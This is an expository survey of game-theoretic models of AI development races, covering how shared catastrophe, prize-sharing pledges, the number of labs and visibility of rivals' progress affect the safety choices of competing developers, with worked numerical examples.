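Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time. That would be worth 150 per round, but the developer has only a 40 percent chance of keeping the prize, so it expects 60. Two unsafe developers expect 30 each. Both would be better off if both were safe than if both were unsafe, yet each expects to earn more by being unsafe whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though one developer's setback never harms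 the other.

The private risk does not deter developers because a setback takes away only what the unsafe developer has won. A careful developer that loses the race to an unsafe rival wins almost nothing, so it gives up very little by taking the same risk.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers without assuming that they work this out. The developers tend to copy whoever is earning more and occasionally try another strategy. The three strategies are always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer begins with safe work and then copies its rival's previous move.

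When the prize is close and large, whether safe or unsafe development spreads depends mainly on the speed advantage v of unsafe development and its risk p. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/v, but safe development tends to displace unsafe development only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

- Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and also earns the developers more. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.
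- Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe work spreads although the developers would all earn more by being safe. This is the dilemma zone, where they recommend regulation.
- Above 0.78, the risk is high enough for safe work to spread without regulation. They call this the compliance zone.

These zones are based only on the developers' earnings, so a risk in the innovation zone could still be unacceptable to the public. Conditional safety doesn't move the boundaries in a short race, because a developer that starts safely against an unsafe rival falls behind in the first round and never catches up.

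If the prize is very distant, market income matters more than arriving first. Speed then hardly affects the outcome, and the chance of getting caught becomes important. Safe and conditionally safe developers do much better, and sometimes they take more care than would maximize their joint earnings.

Han and colleagues also test what happens if a setback destroys part or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race, this makes little difference, since the safe rival has almost nothing to lose. That seems to conflict with the extension of the 2013 model, in which containing the disaster nearly doubled the level of safety. The results differ because bystanders keep more in the extension, which leaves each with a business worth half as much as victory. In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, a safe rival that loses the race gets only a little market income, and the prize disappears if the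 unsafe winner has a setback.

Suppose instead that the careful developer could finish its work and collect the prize whenever its unsafe rival failed. It would collect the prize 60 percent of the time and average 60 per round, more than it could earn by cutting safety too. A developer would still gain by cutting safety against a careful rival, but it would no longer be an equilibrium for both to do so. Strong defenses therefore do more good if the market stays open after someone else's accident.

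The pattern of competition also affects how common unsafe work is, regardless of who could win a fight. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) runs the same race on networks in which developers compete only with their neighbors. A regular grid gives nearly the same results as a population in which everyone competes with everyone. If a few developers have many competitors and most have few, unsafe work becomes much rarer in almost all conditions.

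### When ruin is shared

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the opposite assumption about disasters. In its model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth V. The AGI works safely with probability q and otherwise causes ruin, in which case each player loses D. The player that deploys first also pays an investment cost I, and the other gets a share f of the AGI's value.

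Suppose V is 50, q is 0.8, D is 200, I is 10 and f is 0. The first player to deploy gains an expected 40 from the AGI, loses an expected 40 to ruin and loses a further 10 from I, for a total of −10. The other player gets nothing from the AGI and still bears the expected loss from ruin, so its total is −40. Deploying first brings an expected loss, but it is 30 better than letting the rival deploy first. If the loss from ruin, D, doubles to 400, the totals become −50 and −80, and the difference is still 30.

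In general, the advantage of going first is

(1 − 2f)qV − I,

which does not contain D. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The players prefer to go first whenever V is above 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region." Doubling D extends the top of the range to 112.5 and leaves the bottom where it was, so a worse catastrophe creates more situations in which players deploy at an expected loss.

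Offense dominance enters this model in two places. Tan sets f close to zero, arguing that AGI would let the leader dominate the follower militarily, politically and economically. Tan also assumes that the follower suffers fully from the leader's failure.

The shared ruin is the more important assumption. If an unsafe AGI ruined only the player that deployed it, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying −10, so both players would wait until V reached 62.5, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan draws a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so the damage from a war discourages an attack.

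The race does not need complete dominance, however. When the follower gets 30 percent of the AGI's value (f = 0.3), the players start racing at a value of about 31 instead of 12.5, but they still deploy at a loss over a wide range. That range disappears only when the follower gets about 44 percent. An ordinary commercial lead could therefore produce the same effect, as long as the players share the ruin.

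The cancellation also requires that the rival deploy immediately, with the same chance of failure, if the first player waits. Suppose the rival would instead use the extra time to raise its chance of success to 98 percent. The first player's expected loss would then be 4 if it waits, compared with 10 if it deploys. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because waiting now reduces its probability.

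When a disaster would ruin everyone, a developer may also race because it considers itself more careful than its rivals. Tan calls this motive a saviour premium and measures it as D times the difference between the two chances of success. If D is 200 and a player believes its own AGI would work with probability 0.8 and its rival's with 0.7, the premium is 20. That is twice the investment cost, so the player would deploy first even if the AGI were worth nothing to it. If disasters stayed local, the premium would be zero, and concern about a careless rival would no longer be a reason to hurry.

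In Han's model, unsafe developers race because they expect to gain by it, whereas Tan's players may race even when they expect a loss, because they expect to lose more by waiting. Containing disasters would stop developers who race at an expected loss, but not those who expect to gain.

### Sharing the prize

If the contest for the prize drives the race, developers can weaken it by agreeing to share the prize, whatever the balance between attack and defense. The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues study works this way. If the winner gives away a share t of its prize, and developers value the recipients at a fraction g of keeping the money, enmity shrinks from e to

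e(1 − t)/(1 − t + tg).

Suppose the five developers, again with enmity at 0.5, shared disasters and no information about capabilities, value money given to the recipients 60 percent as much as money they keep. A pledge of about 71 percent of the prize reduces their effective enmity to 0.2, which is just low enough for everyone to choose complete safety. The chance of disaster falls from 60 percent to zero without any improvement in defenses. Each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.60, because the added safety is worth more to them than the money they give up.

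A more dangerous race gives developers a stronger reason to sign. These five would gain from giving away the entire prize if they valued giving it to the recipients more than 24 percent as much as keeping it. Bova and colleagues also consider a developer that knows it is ahead, but not far enough ahead to be completely safe. That leader still benefits from some pledge if it values giving the money to the recipients at least half as much as keeping it, so developers that sign early may not want to withdraw when they learn who is winning.

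The arithmetic assumes that the prize can be transferred, which is realistic for profits and perhaps for shares in a company, but less so for military superiority. Prestige is hard to share too, because only one team can be first. Strong defenses would also make the pledge more credible, because courts and governments could still enforce the contract against a powerful winner.

### What is left of the argument when defense is strong

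Two premises of the case for a single project still hold in a world that favors defense, because precautions still take time and arriving first still brings profit and status. The premise that a disaster harms others besides the developer that caused it holds only in part. One company's accident could still lead to a ban or a market collapse, but a failed AI could no longer ruin everyone by force.

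Rivals would still take more risk than they would choose together, but the difference would be much smaller. In the example with five developers, containing disasters cuts the average gain from ending the race from 72 to 12. If enmity also halves, the gain is only 5. These figures depend on the assumed values, and they would be less favorable if failed developers escaped the cost of their mistakes. But a single project would have a much smaller benefit to weigh against its disadvantages, and liability rules or a shared prize might secure most of that benefit without a merger.

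The separate security argument would be weakened more, because attackers would usually fail in this world. The strongest case for a single project therefore needs offense dominance, even though the race does not.

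## How does the number of competitors change the danger?

Adding developers can raise or lower the danger, depending on what stays the same when they join. Suppose two labs each own 600 units of computing power. A third lab might take its share from the same 1,200 units, leaving each lab with 400, or it might bring another 600 of its own, raising the total to 1,800.

Adding a lab can increase the danger even if nobody behaves differently. If each lab has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a third lab raises the combined chance from 19 to 27 percent. To study incentives alone, an economist can remove this effect by assuming that three labs are together as dangerous as two working at the same speed.

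Assumptions like these can reverse a result. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. A year later, Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and a third co-author used a different model and found the opposite, that more firms bring more speed and more risk.

| Model | What a new competitor brings | What happens to the danger |
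|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A capability of its own, drawn at random | Usually rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Nothing, since more firms divide the same resources | Rises |
| Polborn | Another contestant, but no extra danger at a given level of restraint | Falls, after the second competitor |
| Gan, main version | Its own computing power, but no extra danger at a given speed | Rises |
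| Gan, alternative version | Its own computing power and its own source of danger | Rises, even where each lab slows down |

The "usually" in the first row allows for the 2013 races in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability.

### Dividing a fixed pool

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole moves resources from safety to speed.

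For example, suppose two firms have 600 units of resources each, and each spends 200 on speed and 400 on safety. If the same 1,200 units were split equally among four firms, each might feel more pressure and spend 150 on speed and 150 on safety. The industry's total spending on speed would rise from 400 to 600, while the safety work behind the winning system would fall from 400 to 150.

Competition explains only part of that fall. If the four firms had kept the original proportions, each would still have had only 200 units for safety, because the 800 units that two larger firms had split would be divided among four. Firms that shared their safety findings could recover some of this loss without merging. The shift toward speed is harder to undo because it comes from the firms' wish to beat one another.

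When the number of competing firms reaches a critical level, the expected value of AGI becomes negative, even for the winner. Suppose the winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, a loser gains nothing, and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, reaching AGI is worth 70 − 30 = 40 to the winner. If extra competitors push the chance to 60 percent, it is worth 40 − 60 = −20. But a firm that lets an equally careless rival win can expect −60, so racing is still the better choice, even though all the firms would prefer that nobody built AGI.

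Tan describes the same trap for two players, but here the number of firms can determine whether it exists. In its account of the work, UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors teach, uses the trap to explain why some heads of AI companies warn publicly about the technology while investing billions in it. The trap also gives firms a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure on each.

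### When more resources make firms safer

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also make an AGI catastrophe less likely, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely. One plausible reason is that a firm with something to gain from AGI also has a reason to make it work, whereas firms in a field larger than the critical number race mainly because the others do.

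A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry. It would delay AGI, but it might also leave each firm with too little to spend on safety. Dziuda, a co-author of the model, suggests limiting the number of competitors instead and then supporting those that remain. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager likewise find that the effect of resources depends on the circumstances, with cheaper computing power reducing safety if the effort needed to make a system safe grows quickly enough with its performance.

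Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that three other policies can also help in some environments:

- **Consolidation** reverses the effect of dividing the pool. Fewer firms, each with more resources, put a smaller share into speed.
- **Commitment** helps if a firm can convincingly bind itself to slower and safer development. Its competitors then respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan is less optimistic, finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.
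- **A cautious public project** can offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

The public project adds a competitor but still reduces the danger. A new entrant's goals can evidently matter more than the number of entrants. Presumably the project would also have to be a serious contender, since private firms would have little reason to respond to one that could never win.

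### Why two rivals might be the worst number

Polborn begins with the Manhattan Project physicists who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In this model, each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps in the contest that follows, but if any player goes past some unknown threshold, the result is catastrophic for everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

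A player that is more careful than the least careful one reduces its own chance of winning without making the world any safer. In equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same level of caution, and the one that most wants to win determines how low the risk can go.

Let v be the value of winning to that player, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1. Let α (alpha) measure how strongly the contest favors the more powerful technology. If the danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula for the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

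**1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]**.

With v = 0.1, the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With α = 30, a player whose restrictions are 5 percent looser than its only rival's wins 81 percent of the time. At these values, two players run a 42 percent risk of catastrophe. The risk is so high because a player can probably win by being slightly more reckless than its rival.

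As more players join, the same small step is less likely to put a player ahead of all the others, so it becomes less tempting. The player's own loss from a catastrophe hardly shrinks, because dying is just as bad for that player whether one other player dies or nine do. For ten players, the formula gives a risk of 21 percent.

That figure is too low, because the formula covers only very small steps. At a risk of 21 percent, one of the ten players could loosen its restrictions by 10 percent, raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, and be better off overall. No such jump benefits a player once the risk reaches about 34 percent. Two players are still the worst case in this example, but extra players reduce the danger less than the formula implies. The model also always has a second equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, and nothing guarantees that the players will settle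 on the safer one.

A single developer in this model would take no risk, because it has nobody to beat. But partial mergers could be harmful, because going from ten developers to two raises the risk, and only the final merger removes it. This result holds when v is at most 1, meaning that no developer would give up a safe defeat for an even chance of victory or catastrophe.

The later model differs partly because safety there uses scarce resources. In Polborn's 2025 model, the only drawback of restrictions is that they weaken a player in the contest, and a new player takes no resources from the others. Real safety work needs staff and computing power, so the later assumption seems closer to AI labs' situation. But the earlier result weakens the common argument that each of ten labs will care only a tenth as much about a disaster, because if the disaster would kill the labs' owners, each owner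 stands to lose their own life however many labs there are.

### A takeoff in months

Gan quantifies the race by modeling labs during a takeoff period, which runs from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

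Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and better AI helps with the research. By the end of the period, the same computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the beginning. A lab that uses half its computing power for capability research finishes in 18 months but takes about 15 months to get halfway. Using a quarter instead delays the finish only to 22.1 months, because a slower lab has more computing power when it reaches each later stage.

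A lab runs some risk in every month that it has a powerful model in use, and a further risk whenever it trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both risks grow with capability and fall as safety knowledge accumulates. If S is the stock of safety knowledge, the danger at any stage is e⁻ˢ times what it would be with no such knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

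A delay therefore gives labs more time to learn before they build the most dangerous systems, but also exposes them for longer to the systems they already have. Gan adds up the monthly risk over the whole period to get the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which racing labs cross in the last three months.

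### When a racing lab accepts a delay

How much safer must one more month make the world before a lab is willing to wait? Gan's answer uses four quantities:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much value a lab loses by receiving its payoff a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ (kappa) is how strongly the contest rewards speed. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e raised to the power κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
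- π (pi) is the prize as a share of everything at stake for the industry. With a prize worth three times the rest of one lab's business, and three labs, π is 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5.

Consider one of three equal labs that could finish a month earlier. It gains 0.25 percent from getting its payoff sooner. It also raises its chance of the prize by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.67 percentage points. The lab's expected stake is its existing business, worth 1, plus a one-third chance of a prize worth 3, for a total of 2. An extra 1.67 percent chance of winning 3 is worth 0.05, which is 2.5 percent of that stake. In total, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent to the lab. In symbols, the gain is

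r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

On the other side is the added danger. Let V be the cumulative hazard that the industry would avoid if every lab took one more month. Gan's main version gives each lab 1/N of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay avoids only V/N. The lab waits if V/N is at least as large as the gain from speed. Multiplying both sides by N gives the rule:

**V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. The 0.75 consists of 0.25 from discounting and 0.50 from the hazard externality, which arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

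A reduction of 8.3 percent lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083, from 1.39 to about 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. Racing labs reject any month of delay that would bring a smaller reduction. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the labs would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because they would all arrive together and none would fall behind.

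Labs that are already slow have accumulated more safety knowledge, so another month of delay helps them less. In Gan's main calibration, V falls as labs cut their research, until it equals the amount they demand. Racing labs stop slowing down early, while labs under a common rule keep slowing down for years.

### From two labs to five

Adding a lab raises the required reduction for two reasons. Each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it adds, and each has one more rival whose chance of winning the prize it can take. The table gives Gan's results for the case where the industry's danger, when all labs move at the same speed, does not depend on the number of labs.

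| | Hazard reduction required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing labs | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

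The risk stops rising after four labs only because labs are by then already putting the maximum 95 percent of their computing power into research, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety. With one lab, the contest term disappears and the required reduction is just r, so a sole developer in this model would move at the pace of the common rule.

A delay of more than four years may be unrealistic. If the common rule could delay the finish by 12 months at most, it could achieve at best a takeoff of 30 months and a risk of 47 percent, only a little better than the race between two labs. Halving κ, so that a head start counts for half as much, would have a similar effect without removing any lab. With three labs, the takeoff would then last 29.4 months and the risk would be 49 percent.

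### The contest and the shared harm

Gan tests how much each force matters by removing it. Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and removes the hazard externality by making each lab count all the danger its own research adds. Each cell below shows the reduction three labs would require for a month's delay, followed by the probability of catastrophe.

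| | Speed helps win the prize | A lottery awards the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | 8.3%, with 75% risk | 0.75%, with 12% risk |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75%, with 33% risk | 0.25%, with 6% risk |

Replacing the race with the common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, so the contest appears to account for 91 percent of the drop. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the drop. The average of the two shares is about 65 percent.

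The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Either repair would therefore greatly reduce the danger on its own. In this example, sharing the prize would remove most of the danger even if every lab still ignored two thirds of the harm it added.

The contest matters less when the technology is less dangerous. If the risk at racing speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that gap if it is counted first but only 20 percent if it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality is on average the larger problem.

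### Assumptions behind the percentages

The 75 percent risk, the 18-month takeoff and the number of labs all come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. Its authors say they are highly uncertain and offer the figures "for the sake of example." They also suggest that a good regulatory regime could cut the risk to around 40 percent, a figure Gan uses to set how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

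Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then picks the κ that makes this their best choice. Because the speed is assumed, the calculation shows only how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race that fast. In the 25 percent case, this assumption requires a κ of only about 0.01, so a year's lead would improve a lab's odds by about 12 percent instead of multiplying them by 2.5. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

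The direction of the results is more robust than their size. With a full-speed takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, coordination still lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent. With takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes half of computing power the equilibrium choice, but labs with the original κ race as hard as they can.

Safety effort is also an input that Gan sets. If the labs could choose it, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in this model. When Gan requires every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, three racing labs put all the rest into capability research. The risk falls only to 54 percent, whereas a common rule with the same share for safety lowers it to about 4 percent.

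### When every lab adds its own danger

In Gan's model so far, a new lab makes the others race harder but adds no danger of its own. This isolates the incentive to race, but it is unrealistic, because a fifth lab would have its own models that could escape or fail. Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the total in the original three-lab industry.

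Each lab now counts a third of the danger it adds, however many rivals it has, so more rivals can change its behavior only through the contest for the prize. That contest weakens as the field grows beyond three labs, because a lab with many rivals has a small chance of winning and another month of lead raises that chance by less. The same effect makes additional players more careful in Polborn's model.

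With Gan's other values unchanged, the reduction a lab requires for a month's delay is 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three, 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five. A lab therefore chooses the same speed whether there are two labs or five. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives a research share of about 34 percent in both cases, compared with 50 percent for three labs.

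Each lab slows down when the number of labs grows from three to five, but the total danger still rises. Five labs carry two and a half times as much hazard as two labs moving at the same speed. The probability of catastrophe is roughly 55 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 87 percent with five. Gan finds that total risk rises with every added lab from one to five in this version of the model, but this is a numerical result, not a general law.

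One lab's caution can be a misleading guide to the danger from the whole industry. A lab might become more careful as its industry grows, but that would not be evidence that the industry had become safer. After a merger, the remaining labs might each move faster while the total danger fell, provided the merger removed a source of danger. A merged company that kept running both labs' models might remove very little danger.

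### Merging leaders or laggards

None of these papers directly compares a merger of leading labs with a merger of weaker ones. But their formulas suggest that a merger of leading labs would usually matter more, because a lab has most to gain from speed when a rival is close.

The 2013 model with public information gives the sharpest contrast. Suppose four teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's margin is 0.05, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. If the top two merge and their combined capability is still 0.9, the margin grows to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. If the bottom two merge, nothing changes unless the new team's capability exceeds 0.85. If it reaches 0.9, the new team ties with the leader and safety falls to zero.

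Gan's contest formula gives a weaker version of the same result. When two labs are tied for the lead and two laggards are both two years behind, finishing a month earlier raises a leader's expected payoff by about 2.4 percent through the contest. If the laggards merge and stay two years behind, this falls only to 2.3 percent, and if the merged lab halves the gap, it returns to 2.4 percent. If the leaders merge instead and combine their businesses, it falls to 1.0 percent. These figures hold the labs' arrival dates fixed and leave out changes in how much of the danger each lab takes into account, so they illustrate only the incentive the prize creates.

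Other models support the idea that a large lead leaves room for caution. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that a big enough subsidy to one developer lets it win the race and reach a high level of safety. In the slower equilibrium of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the follower always races, while the leader can pause until safety research or the follower catches up. A merger that brought the follower closer would presumably shorten that pause.

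But trailing labs can still be dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fall behind in a simulated race make more unsafe choices. If a trailing lab can cause a shared disaster without winning, buying it and shutting down its most dangerous work could be worth more than the contest formulas imply. Polborn's model also supports this, because the player that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone, and that player could be a small one.

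Market forces may also produce the less useful kind of merger. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals. If those rivals were mostly laggards, the number of labs could fall sharply with little change to the race between the leaders.

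## Is it safer when rivals can see each other's progress?

In the 2013 model, teams that knew nothing about anyone's capability were never in more danger than teams that knew something. Some later models find that openness makes a race safer. Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what the rivals can see. A developer may know any of four things about a rival:

- how capable it is, such as how far its best model is ahead or behind
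- whether it has slowed down or stopped
- what methods it has found, in enough detail to copy them
- how dangerous it thinks the technology is

A lab could let an outsider measure its best model without explaining how the model was trained, or publish a training method without saying whether it has paused. These disclosures affect rivals differently. A developer that knows how capable a rival's model is can tell whether cutting corners could change who wins. Learning that a rival has paused may give it a reason to pause too, while learning a rival's methods can eliminate that rival's lead.

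### When it helps to reveal capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the 2013 model, but their race has two states, and the one with the lower score can still win. A lead of d in score multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(md), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and at m = 50 it gives more than 99 percent. The 2013 model is the limit as m grows without bound.

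Suppose the states are exactly level, both know it, and both choose safety level s. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Turning a loss into a win is worth se, where e is enmity, just as in the 2013 model. The cut costs ε/2, because the state would have won half of the races anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

**s = 2/(em)**,

with a maximum of 1. Level teams in the 2013 model dropped all precautions, and this formula agrees, since s approaches zero as m grows. But at full enmity and m = 6, level states still choose a safety of 0.33.

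The table extends the calculation to unequal states. It shows the chance of disaster at full enmity when both capabilities are public.

| Leader's margin in capability | Any lead decides the race | m = 6 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 19% | 12% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because a small cut in safety no longer decides who wins. But it makes a lopsided race more dangerous, because the weaker state takes fewer precautions and now sometimes wins.

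When states know only their own capability, luck helps less. A weak state can't tell whether its rival is just ahead or out of reach, so it keeps taking risks where a better-informed state might give up. So as m falls, the risk drops more slowly under private information than under public. In one of the paper's examples, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every m.

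Revealing capability does the most harm when rivals are close and decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works.

The paper illustrates the theory with historical cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program and did not set off a race. Most countries without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are, and have accepted a treaty that forbids them from acquiring these weapons.

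The remaining case is the race to build long-range missiles. American officials rushed to build more because they wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 they had learned that the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If ignorance had been driving the race, this discovery should have slowed it, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The cases also differ in many ways besides what rivals knew about each other, so they show that the mechanism is plausible but don't test it.

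### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what changes when a firm knows whether its rival is still advancing. In their model, two firms start level and advance at the same steady speed, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A collapse would end both firms' profits. The risk of collapse depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

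Suppose each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent. The risk of collapse starts at a rate of 10 percent a year and doubles every year. If a firm's rival has stopped for good, the firm gains from continuing only while its profit's growth rate is higher than the yearly risk of losing everything. That risk reaches 50 percent a year after 2.3 years, so the firm would stop then.

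If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point. The proof works backward from the last firm still running:

1. At 2.3 years, a firm whose rival has already stopped will stop too, because further progress isn't worth the risk.
2. If both are still running at 2.3 years, either can therefore stop and know that the other will see it and stop at once.
3. The best a firm could hope for by continuing is that its rival stays where it is. Even then, continuing would be worse than stopping, so both stop.

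The argument also works for more than two firms, since each firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will stop in turn. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, the frontier ends up between two limits. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its equally advanced rival made no further progress, and the lower limit is where it would stop if its rival had made no progress at all. In this example, both limits are 2.3 years.

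Seeing each other's progress prevents an endless race here, but without a binding agreement the firms still stop too late. Progress by both firms together raises each one's profit at a rate of only 25 percent, because their gains partly cancel out. If they could bind themselves to stop together, they would do so after 1.3 years, when the risk reaches 25 percent. The total chance of collapse would then be 19 percent instead of 44 percent. But if one firm stopped alone at 1.3 years, its rival would continue for another year.

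### When the news arrives slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses profit to a rival that is still advancing and remains exposed to the collapse. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which a collapse is certain.

How long is long enough? When the risk of collapse is constant, the critical average delay is

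(λ − α + β)/(rα).

Here λ is the risk, r is the discount rate, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β is the rate at which it lowers its rival's. The formula applies when λ is above α, so that both firms would be better off stopping at once. With r at 10 percent a year, α at 50 percent and β at 25 percent, the critical delay is about 5 years if λ is barely above 50 percent, and 15 years if λ is 100 percent a year (a 63 percent chance of collapse within the first year).

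These delays are so long that even poor monitoring would rule out an endless race between firms that trust each other to be rational. With even longer delays, the firms could race forever, but there are still equilibria in which both stop.

Even when firms learn of each other's progress faster, each still prefers the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second gets a little further ahead. But that firm gains ground only until it notices that its rival has stopped, while holding out endangers both firms. If detection is fast enough, the firms may still overshoot the stopping point, but the upper limit on the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

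### When firms doubt that a rival will ever stop

Trust matters more than speed in these examples. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some probability of being a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever its rival does. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational, and it falls into three zones.

- With low trust, every equilibrium is a race to ruin, because a firm that stops will probably be stopping alone.
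- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once or may race forever. Each is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but neither is willing to go first.
- With high trust, going first becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this is limited, and the limit falls quickly as trust rises.

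Faster detection can move firms from medium trust to low trust before it moves them to high trust. The table uses the numbers above, with λ at 100 percent a year, and assumes each firm believes its rival has only an 8 percent chance of being rational. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current annual profit. If both firms were certain to stop, each would get 10.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Both race forever | Stop now, as a rational rival would too | Let a rational rival stop now, and stop on seeing it | Stop first, so that a rational rival follows |
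|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| 1 year | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 1 month | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 1.43 |

If a firm takes three years to find out whether its rival has stopped, racing until it has confirmation is slightly worse than stopping, so rational firms can stop together. If it takes one year, waiting for confirmation is better, because the firm can protect itself against a rival that never stops and still find out fairly soon if the rival has stopped. A rational rival reasons the same way, so the plan to stop together fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both race.

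When the delay is only a month, showing restraint first is better than racing forever, because a rational rival would soon follow. Restraint is possible again, though now one firm has to lead, and it isn't guaranteed. At this level of trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 38 percent. At 50 percent trust, it would be at most 0.3 percent.

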